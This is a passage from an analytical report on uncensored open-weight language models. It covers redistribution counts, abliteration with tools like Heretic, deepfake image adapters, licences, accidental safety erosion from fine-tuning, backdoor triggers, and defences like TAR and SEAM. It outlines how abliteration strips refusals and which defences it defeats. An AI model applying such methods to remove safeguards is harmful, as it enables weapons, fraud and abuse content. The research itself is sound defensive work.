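| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

An "original" here is a model whose maker deliberately changed its safety behaviour. A "compressed redistribution" is a repackaged version of such a model, and the repackaging involves no uncensoring of its own. The numbers are counts of repositories, so the same model in three formats may be counted three times.

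The study's headline figure is 2.4 redistributions per original (8,164 divided by 3,471), but the number varies a lot. An account called huihui-ai made 192 of the originals, and other accounts redistributed these about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine each. Without huihui-ai's models, the overall average would be about 1.9.

At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, but only 24% of the accounts that made originals also did this. Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts, mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov, published 52% of the compressed copies, and mradermacher alone published 2,905. That account runs a partly automated service that converts models on request, and 10a Labs counted about 3,000 discussions in its request system.

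These accounts don't all have the same purpose. Triangle104 seems to have selected models with uncensoring keywords in their descriptions. RichardErkhov converts models of every kind, and 364 of its more than 26,000 models are uncensored copies. That is about 1.4%, but 10a Labs gives the share as 6%, so readers should treat 10a Labs' percentages for individual accounts with some caution.

Makers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Most of the new ones were made with Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's activations linked to refusals and removes it from the weights. The share of new uncensored repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has been a little under half since. 10a Labs attributes the shift to the wide availability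 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huihui-ai works mostly with Chinese models, but other leading makers still prefer Western ones.

10a Labs also identified 1,643 applications, from 44,705 candidates on GitHub, that use an uncensored model, recommend one or have one as the default. Chatbots made up 37% of these, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. Models from the Dolphin family were involved in 30% of the applications. The instructions for 43% mentioned Ollama, and those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

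The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic came out, and 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation matters more than the number of models available. That is plausible, but 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones that run ordinary open-weight models. If local AI applications overall grew just as fast, the rise would be weak evidence about uncensored models in particular.

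10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, but said that removing the safeguards is a deliberate choice in every case. That is hard to accept for an application that only recommends Dolphin or uses it to summarise documents, since its developer may have picked the model because it was easy to install. In an earlier search, two security professionals manually reviewed GitHub repositories for Lin and colleagues and confirmed 229 applications built on uncensored models. Most looked benign, and only 14 (6%) had a malicious purpose, which was always sexual role-play or storytelling. The 10a Labs search was later and broader, and used search terms for types of application as well as model names, so it could have found more malicious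 tools, but its labels may also be less accurate.

10a Labs did not check a sample of the labels against human judgement, so the error rate for all these counts is unknown. A test by Lin and colleagues gives a rough idea. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the descriptions of repositories with known labels and judged which models were uncensored, and it was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 is stronger and may well do better. With errors of that size, the large contrasts in the 10a Labs study, such as three accounts producing half the copies, would probably still hold, but the exact percentages might not.

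### Why removing the original leaves the copies

If a hub deletes an original uncensored model, the quantised copies still work, because each one is a complete set of weights in another account's repository. A copy's page may name the deleted model as its base, but the copy runs without it. A delta or adapter does need its base model, but that model is usually the developer's own release, which a hub has little reason to delete.

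Copies also reach sites that Hugging Face does not control. Lin and colleagues searched five other model hubs, by model name and author, for 11,598 uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face. They found 3,826, about a third, on at least one other hub, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. The model cards there listed Hugging Face as the source.

10a Labs cites the Triangle104 account as an example of the same point. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 redistributions persist as copies elsewhere, but does not report how many it found. The deleted repositories made up 11% of all the compressed copies in the study, so the case also shows that losing one large redistributor can remove many copies from a hub at once.

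For this reason, 10a Labs describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the chain. Whether pressure there would have a lasting effect depends on how easily other accounts could take over. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that TheBloke, an account that made many of the most popular quantised models, had become less active by 2025. The number of uncensored models continued to grow, and mradermacher became the largest provider. Hugging Face offers its own tool for converting a model to GGUF, so a replacement would not need much skill. Acting against these accounts would also affect people who rely on them for ordinary models. Another of the top five, mlx-community, is a group of about 4,000 members who convert models to run on Apple computers.

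### Why the counts differ

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress in September 2026. NCITE (2026) put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News in May, gave over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE does not explain how it counted, but it says the number is still rising, and "more than 5,000" could include 6,000, so its lower figure is not evidence of a fall.

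| Source | Number | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models that lack safeguards, including compressed copies | Up to July 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories matching keywords, including compressed copies | Up to 9 September 2025 |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original models with safeguards deliberately removed | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | May 2026 |
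| NCITE | More than 5,000 | Abliterated models | September 2026 |

Most of the gap between the first and third rows comes from compressed copies, which make up 8,647 of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues counted. Removing them leaves about 2,950, fairly close to the 10a Labs figure. The two groups overlap less than these similar totals suggest, because Lin and colleagues go back to 2022 and include merges, which 10a Labs lists separately.

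Lin and colleagues also use a wider definition, counting a model as uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had any. Their list therefore includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J, whose developers never trained them to refuse. These models greatly increase the download figures. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone had nearly 20 million downloads, and the ten most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads in the dataset. The total therefore overstates how often people downloaded models whose safety tuning had been removed.

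Each study's results also depend on how it searched. Sokhansanj looked for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" in names, tags and model cards, but also for "roleplay" and "unlock", which can appear on models that nobody has uncensored. A keyword search also misses uncensored models that have ordinary names. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error by training a classifier on the links between models and datasets. For instance, the classifier could label a model uncensored if someone had tuned it on a dataset of harmful answers, even when the model's description did not mention this. It was right for 98.9% of the models with known labels, compared with 74% for keywords alone. However, those labels came mostly from what publishers had written on their pages, so the test partly measures agreement with publishers' descriptions.

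Models labeled "uncensored" still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Using different prompts and a wider range of models, Lin and colleagues found compliance rates of 69% for uncensored models and 23% for the others.

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, the largest of these counts, were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Together they had 43 million recorded downloads, compared with 38 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times, and another may get it from Ollama without Hugging Face recording it. Five accounts served 61% of the downloads of uncensored models,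 and mradermacher alone served 21.5%.

### Adapters for image models

The most direct successors to the 2023 deltas are LoRA adapters for image models. Users often want a text-to-image model to draw something it handles badly, such as a certain style or person. They can train an adapter on a set of pictures and share it. If the pictures are photographs of a real person, the adapter can be used to make fake images of that person.

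In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the metadata of thousands of these variants on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They report in the published version more than 34,000 variants meant to produce images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and most of the people they depicted were women, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. In May 2025 Civitai committed to removing deepfakes of identifiable people, and the Oxford Internet Institute, in a notice of the same title (2025), expected all the variants in the study to be removed. Civitai was by then an established business that had raised more than $5 million, including from the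 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

An adapter for a private person's face gives the model something it did not have before, whereas abliteration removes a language model's refusals but adds no new knowledge. Stronger refusal training in the base model would therefore not address the whole problem, because the user adds the harmful part.

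People can also use image models without downloading them, through Hugging Face Spaces, small applications that run on the hub's site. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) investigated the most widely used Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly all targeted women, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Some of the requests may have failed, and the monitored Spaces may not be typical of Hugging Face generally.

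### Firms that sell access

Some companies host uncensored models themselves and charge for access. Lin and colleagues looked at 188 websites that advertised uncensored text generation and identified open-weight uncensored models behind 52 of them. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered on 37 sites, and ten sites offered hacking help or malicious code. Muah.AI charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. The 52 sites used 98 uncensored models, 25 of which had licences that did not allow commercial use. Publishers of uncensored models have much the same problem as Meta had with LLaMA, because a licence does not stop anyone who already has the weights from using them.

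Venice.ai, another such company, sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and several that it advertises as uncensored. It also paid the developer of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of Mistral-Small-24B, which Venice says refuses only 2.2% of requests. Redistributors including mradermacher then published 73 copies on Hugging Face, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that use either the model or Venice's paid service. Venice also sells a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash with its refusals removed by Heretic. Its main uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens.

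Hosting makes the biggest difference for large models. Of the uncensored models in the 10a Labs study, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer. Abliteration.ai offers modified versions of much more capable models, including GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. Customers can use them through a web browser or connect their own software, so they don't need the hardware or skill to run the models themselves. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company is aiming at security professionals who need to reproduce attacks. Some cybersecurity firms find such models useful for testing, while others prefer to tune existing models themselves. Critics expect criminals to use the service too.

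Services like these were unusual a year earlier. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. A company that hosts uncensored models could in principle control access to them as closed developers do. Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer, but customers set its rules, and the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

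## Who can change a released model and what happens to its safety tuning

A released model's licence determines who may change it, but whether someone can depends on their hardware, their skill and the size of the model. People often have permission without the ability, or the ability without permission. A hobbyist may be able to remove a model's refusals even though its licence forbids it, while a small company with full permission to retrain a very large model may be unable to afford the hardware.

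### What the licences allow

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences already used for ordinary software. Both let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, commercially or not, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices with it. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence lists forbidden uses, so someone who removes the refusals from an Apache-licensed model and uploads the result complies with the licence if they include the required notices. Laws against fraud or hacking still apply to anyone who uses the model.

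Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models that came before Gemma 4, also allow modification but attach more conditions:

| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Earlier Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publishing the result | With notices | With the licence, a "Built with Llama" label and a name that starts with "Llama" | With the terms, notices on changed files and the same limits on use |
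| Forbidden uses | None listed | Those in Meta's Acceptable Use Policy | Those in Google's Prohibited Use Policy |
| Large companies | No special rule | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No special rule |
| After a breach | No duty to delete | Meta may end the licence, and the user must delete the model | Google may end the agreement, and the user must delete the model and all derivatives |

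Meta's conditions allow many ordinary ways of changing and sharing its models. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, written by the South Korean phone company SK Telecom to help businesses comply, says that businesses may tune, quantise and merge the older Llama 2 and upload the result to Hugging Face.

The Gemma terms come closer to forbidding the removal of refusals itself. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally making Gemma or a derivative act against the policy. The second ban seems broad enough to cover a derivative made to answer forbidden requests, even if a trained refusal doesn't count as a filter under the first. Anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same limits on the next user.

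Both companies have since moved newer models to Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the change in April, saying it would spare developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. The older terms still apply to the older models, so removing the refusals from Gemma 3 probably breaches Google's terms, but removing them from the more capable Gemma 4 does not breach its licence.

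Custom terms are also hard to enforce against someone who runs a model in private. Google reserves the right to restrict use of the earlier Gemma models "remotely or otherwise". It could do this for a model hosted on its own servers, but it has no obvious way to do so for a copy on someone else's computer. The terms have more force against an identifiable company with contracts and a legal department, but such a company is also less likely to want an uncensored model.

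### What a gated download checks

A gated repository collects a username and an email address from each person who requests access, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, and the publisher can add questions. The publisher grants access to individuals, so one employee's approval does not cover the rest of the company.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a gated collection of models approves access requests automatically by default. Automatic approval checks only that the visitor has an account and has accepted the conditions.

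Manual review is more thorough, but it relies heavily on what applicants write about themselves. After Meta denied an applicant access to SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images, the applicant appealed in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*. The appeal gave an occupation, a country and a description of the project, and promised not to use the model for surveillance, biometric identification or military purposes. A reviewer might be able to confirm the occupation, but not whether the applicant will keep the promise.

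Rejected applicants also have other options. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked why Meta had approved a request on its own site but refused one on Hugging Face. The reply said that Meta, not Hugging Face, makes these decisions and that other models were available to anyone who looked for them.

### What a hobbyist, a company and a state can each do

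Changing a model usually takes more memory than running it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes. Training an adapter adds little to that, so it can fit on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics card. Full tuning also stores several extra numbers for every weight. In a common setup, the total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 480 gigabytes, which takes at least six such cards and in practice more.

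Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a minimum of one 80-gigabyte card for training an adapter on Meta's 30-billion-weight model and eight for full tuning, which fits this arithmetic. Full tuning by reinforcement learning usually needs more. Running the model is much easier. According to Verdict, Meta measured the speed of a 17-gigabyte compressed version on MacBooks and on a single consumer graphics card.

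A hobbyist can therefore run a 30-billion-weight model at home but would probably rent a data-centre card to train an adapter for it at full precision. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that the two smallest Gemma 4 models run on phones. A good home computer can train adapters for models of that size. Compressing the base model during training lets the same hardware handle larger models. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140. The largest open models are still too big for home computers. The Qwen model with 235 billion weights takes up about 118 gigabytes even at four bits.

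A company can rent an eight-card server and tune every weight of a mid-sized model. It often also has a large stock of its own data, such as support conversations or case files, which a hobbyist lacks. It can pay people to test the result, although the tuning process doesn't require this.

A state can do all of this with the largest open models, so refusals are a small inconvenience to one that has its own AI programme. A state can also continue pretraining a model on its own documents to add knowledge that the developer left out, which is a much bigger change than removing refusals. The licences do little to constrain a state. Meta's and Google's both specify California law and courts, which may mean little to a foreign government.

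Size matters less to people who use somebody else's modified copy, especially if they pay a service such as Abliteration.ai to run it.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, published in The Irish Times, reports a May 2026 test by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used Heretic, the free tool behind most of the recent growth in uncensored models, to modify Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories that described child sexual abuse.

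The test is good evidence that a journalist can do this quickly. It is weaker evidence about how completely the refusals disappear, because the article does not give the number of requests or the share that the models answered. The test also doesn't establish whether the dangerous answers were correct. Someone following wrong instructions for a weapon might fail to build it, though false confidence could still hurt people.

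Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own. 10a Labs counted about as many original uncensored models from all makers combined up to early March, so his model count may include repackaged copies. Weidmann also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

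Google replied that this kind of removal is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its models before launch. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans material that directly supports attacks, but not source code that could be used to develop them, because such code has educational value. Meta declined to comment. None of the three companies disputed that removal works on the models the newspaper tested. Developers have tried to make removal harder, with mixed results.

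### Weakening refusals by accident

A person can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They tuned two models that already refused harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could tune through an online service. Their training data came from public collections of ordinary tasks: the instructions and answers behind Stanford's Alpaca, a similar collection called Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images.

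To measure the damage, they wrote a test from the lists of banned uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It had 30 harmful instructions in each of 11 categories, or 330 in all. GPT-4 read each answer and scored it from 1, harmless, to 5, the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after a single pass through each dataset:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat |
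|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so the change in each pair comes from the tuning. Most harmful requests still failed afterwards, which means the models had lost only part of their safety tuning. They lost more of it under more aggressive training settings. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety weakened most.

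Qi and colleagues suggested that the new training might overwrite what the model had learned about refusing, or might push it towards being helpful at the expense of being harmless. The two models they tested are now old, and later work has tried to find out which data causes the problem and why.

Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write code with security holes could make it hostile or unethical in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version tuned to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. In one test, each model assigned a probability to a sentence in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The base model and the model trained on insecure code gave it similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned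 model gave it a much lower one. Giordani reads this as a return towards the base model's behaviour, so the narrow training may have weakened the earlier tuning instead of teaching the model something new.

The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user said it was for teaching or for testing a security tool. Since the answers in the two datasets were identical, the difference must come from the requests. Giordani found that training on the two datasets also moved the model's weights in unrelated or opposite directions. This suggests that a model learns something from training data about how to treat a request, beyond the words of the answer. Giordani does not claim that the measurements prove erosion caused the bad behaviour, and the study covers one family of models.

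Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that safety weakens when a model is trained to answer requests it would previously have refused, which would explain both results. Even harmless requests can have this effect, because models sometimes refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous. If the model learns a general habit of answering, it can start to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. On three Llama and Qwen models, harmless examples chosen to have this effect weakened safety substantially, while ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage.

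Wang and colleagues also found that some of the supposedly harmless datasets in earlier research contained examples that a content filter flagged. Part of the damage to safety in those studies might have come from a few bad examples in otherwise harmless data. Someone who tunes a model on one of those datasets without checking it could still weaken the model's safety, but the finding makes it less plausible that any training at all ruins safety.

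Other recent papers are more pessimistic. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety, and notes that such examples pass toxicity filters. However, according to Wang and colleagues, at least one of those studies chose its examples for their resemblance to harmful data. Examples not chosen that way, such as 100 ordinary customer emails, might do much less damage.

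Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran their own tests on current open models and confirmed that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can weaken the safety of instruction-tuned ones. They also tested deliberate attacks, whose success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. A result from Llama 2 may therefore not apply to a new Qwen model, and a larger version of the same model may not be safer to tune.

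*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of the same effect in a model that takes images as input. After narrow training on a dataset of faces, the model described a picture of something else as a skydiving scene, and a judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. Further training on harmless examples undid only part of the damage. The score fell to 55, but the new answer was judgemental and relied on stereotypes.

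### Repairing a tuned model

The simplest remedy is to include examples of refusals in the tuning data. When Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca without such examples, 31.8% of its answers to harmful instructions got the worst score. The share fell to 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, both still well above the 5.5% the model started with.

This works only for someone who controls the training. A person who downloads a finished medical or legal adapter usually has neither its training data nor a set of refusals to add. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such adapters by changing their weights directly.

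The researchers trained adapters in eight professional fields for seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion weights. For each adapter, they trained a safe twin on the same professional data with refusals mixed in. They then trained a separate neural network, the translator, to turn an unsafe adapter's weights into weights close to those of its safe twin. Once trained, the translator could process a new adapter in a single pass without any professional or safety data.

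The first designs failed in different ways. One translator made small changes, which preserved the adapter's expertise but left some dangerous answers in place, especially in chemistry, where professional and harmful knowledge overlap. Another pushed all adapters towards the same generic safe behaviour and reduced accuracy on professional questions by 23 percentage points. The final system blends the two, adjusting how much of the stronger correction it applies to each matrix. In chemistry, it refused 77% of harmful requests, compared with 40% for the translator that made small changes.

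On average, the final system lowered the share of harmful prompts that got through from about 70% to 13%, while the repaired adapters kept about 88% of the original adapters' behaviour on harmless professional questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 3.7 points, not much more than the 2.8-point drop from training with refusals from the start. But training with refusals protected far better, letting through only 1.4% of harmful prompts. The repair was also weaker on the two largest models. By the average of the study's three measures, 21% of harmful prompts still worked on Llama-3.1-70B and 23% on Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

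The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public hub, which is encouraging because they had no control over how others made them. Whether an adapter could be repaired depended mainly on the shapes of its matrices, because a translator can process only shapes it was trained on.

The repair takes the user little effort, but someone has to train the translator first. Each base model needs its own translator, trained on dozens of adapters in both safe and unsafe versions. A hub or the model's developer might be willing to do this once for a popular model, but it would make little sense for a model with only a few adapters.

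"Repair" is also slightly misleading, because the base models had no safety tuning and the translator added refusals they had never had. Arazzi and colleagues chose such models deliberately, so that any refusals had to come from the repaired adapter. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the case in Qi and colleagues' study, where tuning weakens a model that was already safe. Arazzi and colleagues also exclude publishers who know about the translator and design an adapter to get past it.

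The results also suggest that safety may not be a single delta that people can move between models. Arazzi and colleagues compared the changes that made adapters safe in different fields, such as medicine and law, and found them almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.028. Two older repair methods, which use a single estimate of the safety direction, lowered the share of successful harmful prompts from 54% to only 47% and 44%. Those tests used instruction-tuned models, which already refused harmful prompts before anyone added the adapters.

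### Does a firm need to test its model again?

Suppose a home insurer downloads an open-weight chat model with 8 billion weights. The developer has published good safety results for the model, and the insurer confirms them with a short test. The insurer then trains an adapter on 20,000 past customer conversations so the model can answer questions about policies and claims. The conversations contain nothing obviously harmful. The insurer has to decide whether the original safety results still apply.

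The developer's safety results don't cover the firm's model, because the developer tested different weights. The firm also has a specific reason to worry about its records, in which insurance staff answer nearly everything customers ask, including questions that sound suspicious out of context, such as how a burglar got past a lock or which kinds of damage are hard to prove. A cautious model might have refused some of these questions. Training it to answer them is a harmless version of the change that Wang and colleagues found most damaging.

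Screening the records helps, but it isn't enough. Some customers will have written threats or abuse, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) warns that even small amounts of unsafe text in a firm's own data can weaken a model's safety, so the firm should look for such messages. But the questions about locks and damage are legitimate, so a filter would leave them in, and the firm needs the model to answer them.

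The number of harmful answers depends on how much the model is used. If it handles 100,000 conversations a month and one in a thousand contains a harmful request, it will receive 100 such requests. At Llama 2's original rate of 0.3%, it would give a seriously harmful answer about once every three months. At the 16.1% rate after tuning on Alpaca, it would give about 16 a month. The insurer's model may well do better than Llama 2 did, but the firm won't know until it runs the test. Testing a few hundred prompts costs little compared with the training and the years of records used for it.

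The firm should run the same harmful prompts on the model before and after tuning, with the system prompt it plans to use. It should test the exact version it will put into service, including any compression. If none of 330 prompts gets a harmful answer, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below 1%. If a category has only 30 prompts and none gets a harmful answer, the firm can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%. The firm should write many more prompts about false claims and forged documents, because fraud matters a great deal to an insurer and was among the categories where safety weakened most in Qi and colleagues' study. It should also include jailbreaks, and some innocent questions to check that the model is still useful.

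A clean test result would be less reassuring if the firm had downloaded the adapter from a stranger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored model that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of plain test prompts, but to 63.3% when they added the hidden trigger. An insurer that trained on its own records has less reason to fear a backdoor, unless someone tampered with those records.

If the test goes badly, the firm is in a better position than the people Arazzi and colleagues had in mind, because it still has its training data. It can add refusals to that data, retrain the adapter and repeat the test. It can also put a filter in front of the model. It will have to repeat the test each time it adds records or moves to a newer base model.

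The firm could reasonably skip most of this testing if, for example, the model only sorts incoming emails into ten fixed categories and the software discards any other output. A customer then can't get a dangerous answer out of the model, however weak its refusals have become. The firm would still need to check that it sorts the emails correctly. Once the same model starts writing replies to customers, the full test is worth doing.

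## Whether safety can be made to survive modification

An insurer that weakens its model's refusals by accident can train them back in. The original developer can't restore refusals that other people remove on purpose, because it doesn't control their copies. It has to build a safeguard into the weights before release and make it hard to undo. Researchers call this property tamper resistance.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

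Casper and colleagues point out that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work difficult. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how many training steps and how much data, computing power and skill an attacker needs. A training step is one adjustment of the weights after the software processes a batch of examples.

A safeguard that fails after 5,000 training steps instead of 500 may cost an attacker only a little more money to remove, unless the extra steps also require data that is hard to get. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models with about 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. At a rental price of $4 an hour per card, that is about $136. They also note that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has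 the equipment, code and skill to run thousands.

A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies the attacker and the attacker's budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) specifies both. Its attacker has the weights and can train them, but only within reasonable limits, such as 500 steps. The paper excludes attackers who rely on jailbreak prompts. It also excludes anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost, since they could build their own model without safeguards.

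Anyone claiming that a model's safety survives modification also needs to measure what the model can still do, because replacing the weights with random numbers would permanently remove every dangerous ability along with all the useful ones.

Even if a safeguard is hard to remove, most of the work falls on the first person to remove it. Once that person uploads the modified model, everyone else can download it. Tamper resistance probably matters most when few people want a particular dangerous ability, or when those who have it don't share it.

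### Declining to answer and not knowing

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A model that declines to answer can therefore look the same in a test as one that never learned the answer, until somebody changes the weights.

Earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Someone who removes the refusals can therefore recover the knowledge they blocked without teaching the model anything. If the model never acquired that knowledge, the attacker has to find correct material and supply it.

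### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to protect the wrapper itself. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), was an early attempt to make a large language model's safeguards withstand further training. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats these steps:

1. The software copies the current weights and trains the copy for several steps on harmful material, as an attacker would.
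2. It measures how unsafe the copy has become.
3. It adjusts the original weights in a direction that should leave the next attacked copy safer.
4. In the same adjustment, it penalises any loss of ability on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average of L_unsafe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_useful(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, L_unsafe measures how far that attack succeeded, and L_useful measures the damage to ordinary ability. The two λ values set the balance between the two measures. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole training run would take a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates this effect by treating the attack's change to the weights as fixed.

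The choice of L_unsafe matters a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by pushing the attacked copy towards spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. By the end of training, this blocked the simulated attacks throughout. When they instead tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the errors jumped in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would still succeed.

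Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks with different data, learning rates and other settings. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, but not the hazardous details. They report that TAR withstood hundreds of training steps and did far better than 12 earlier safeguards at a similar level of general ability. They added some of the attacks after finding that these broke unfinished versions of TAR, which is good practice, but the same team chose both the defence and the tests.

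Other researchers had less success with TAR. According to O'Brien and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and a later study both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result in tests by other people is only several hundred steps.

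### Attacks that involve no training

TAR prepares a model for an attacker who trains it, but abliteration edits the weights without training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether abliteration could get around TAR and a newer defence called SEAM. SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful text damages the model's general ability. Abliteration should not trigger this damage, because it doesn't train the model.

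They applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset that produced a harmful answer. The last column gives each version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before any attack.

| Version | No attack | After abliteration | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 85% | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0 |
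| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4 |

SEAM offered little protection. TAR offered much more, but it made the model much less capable. Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU, and the TAR version kept only about half of the ordinary model's lead over that score. Part of its apparent safety could come from this loss of capability.

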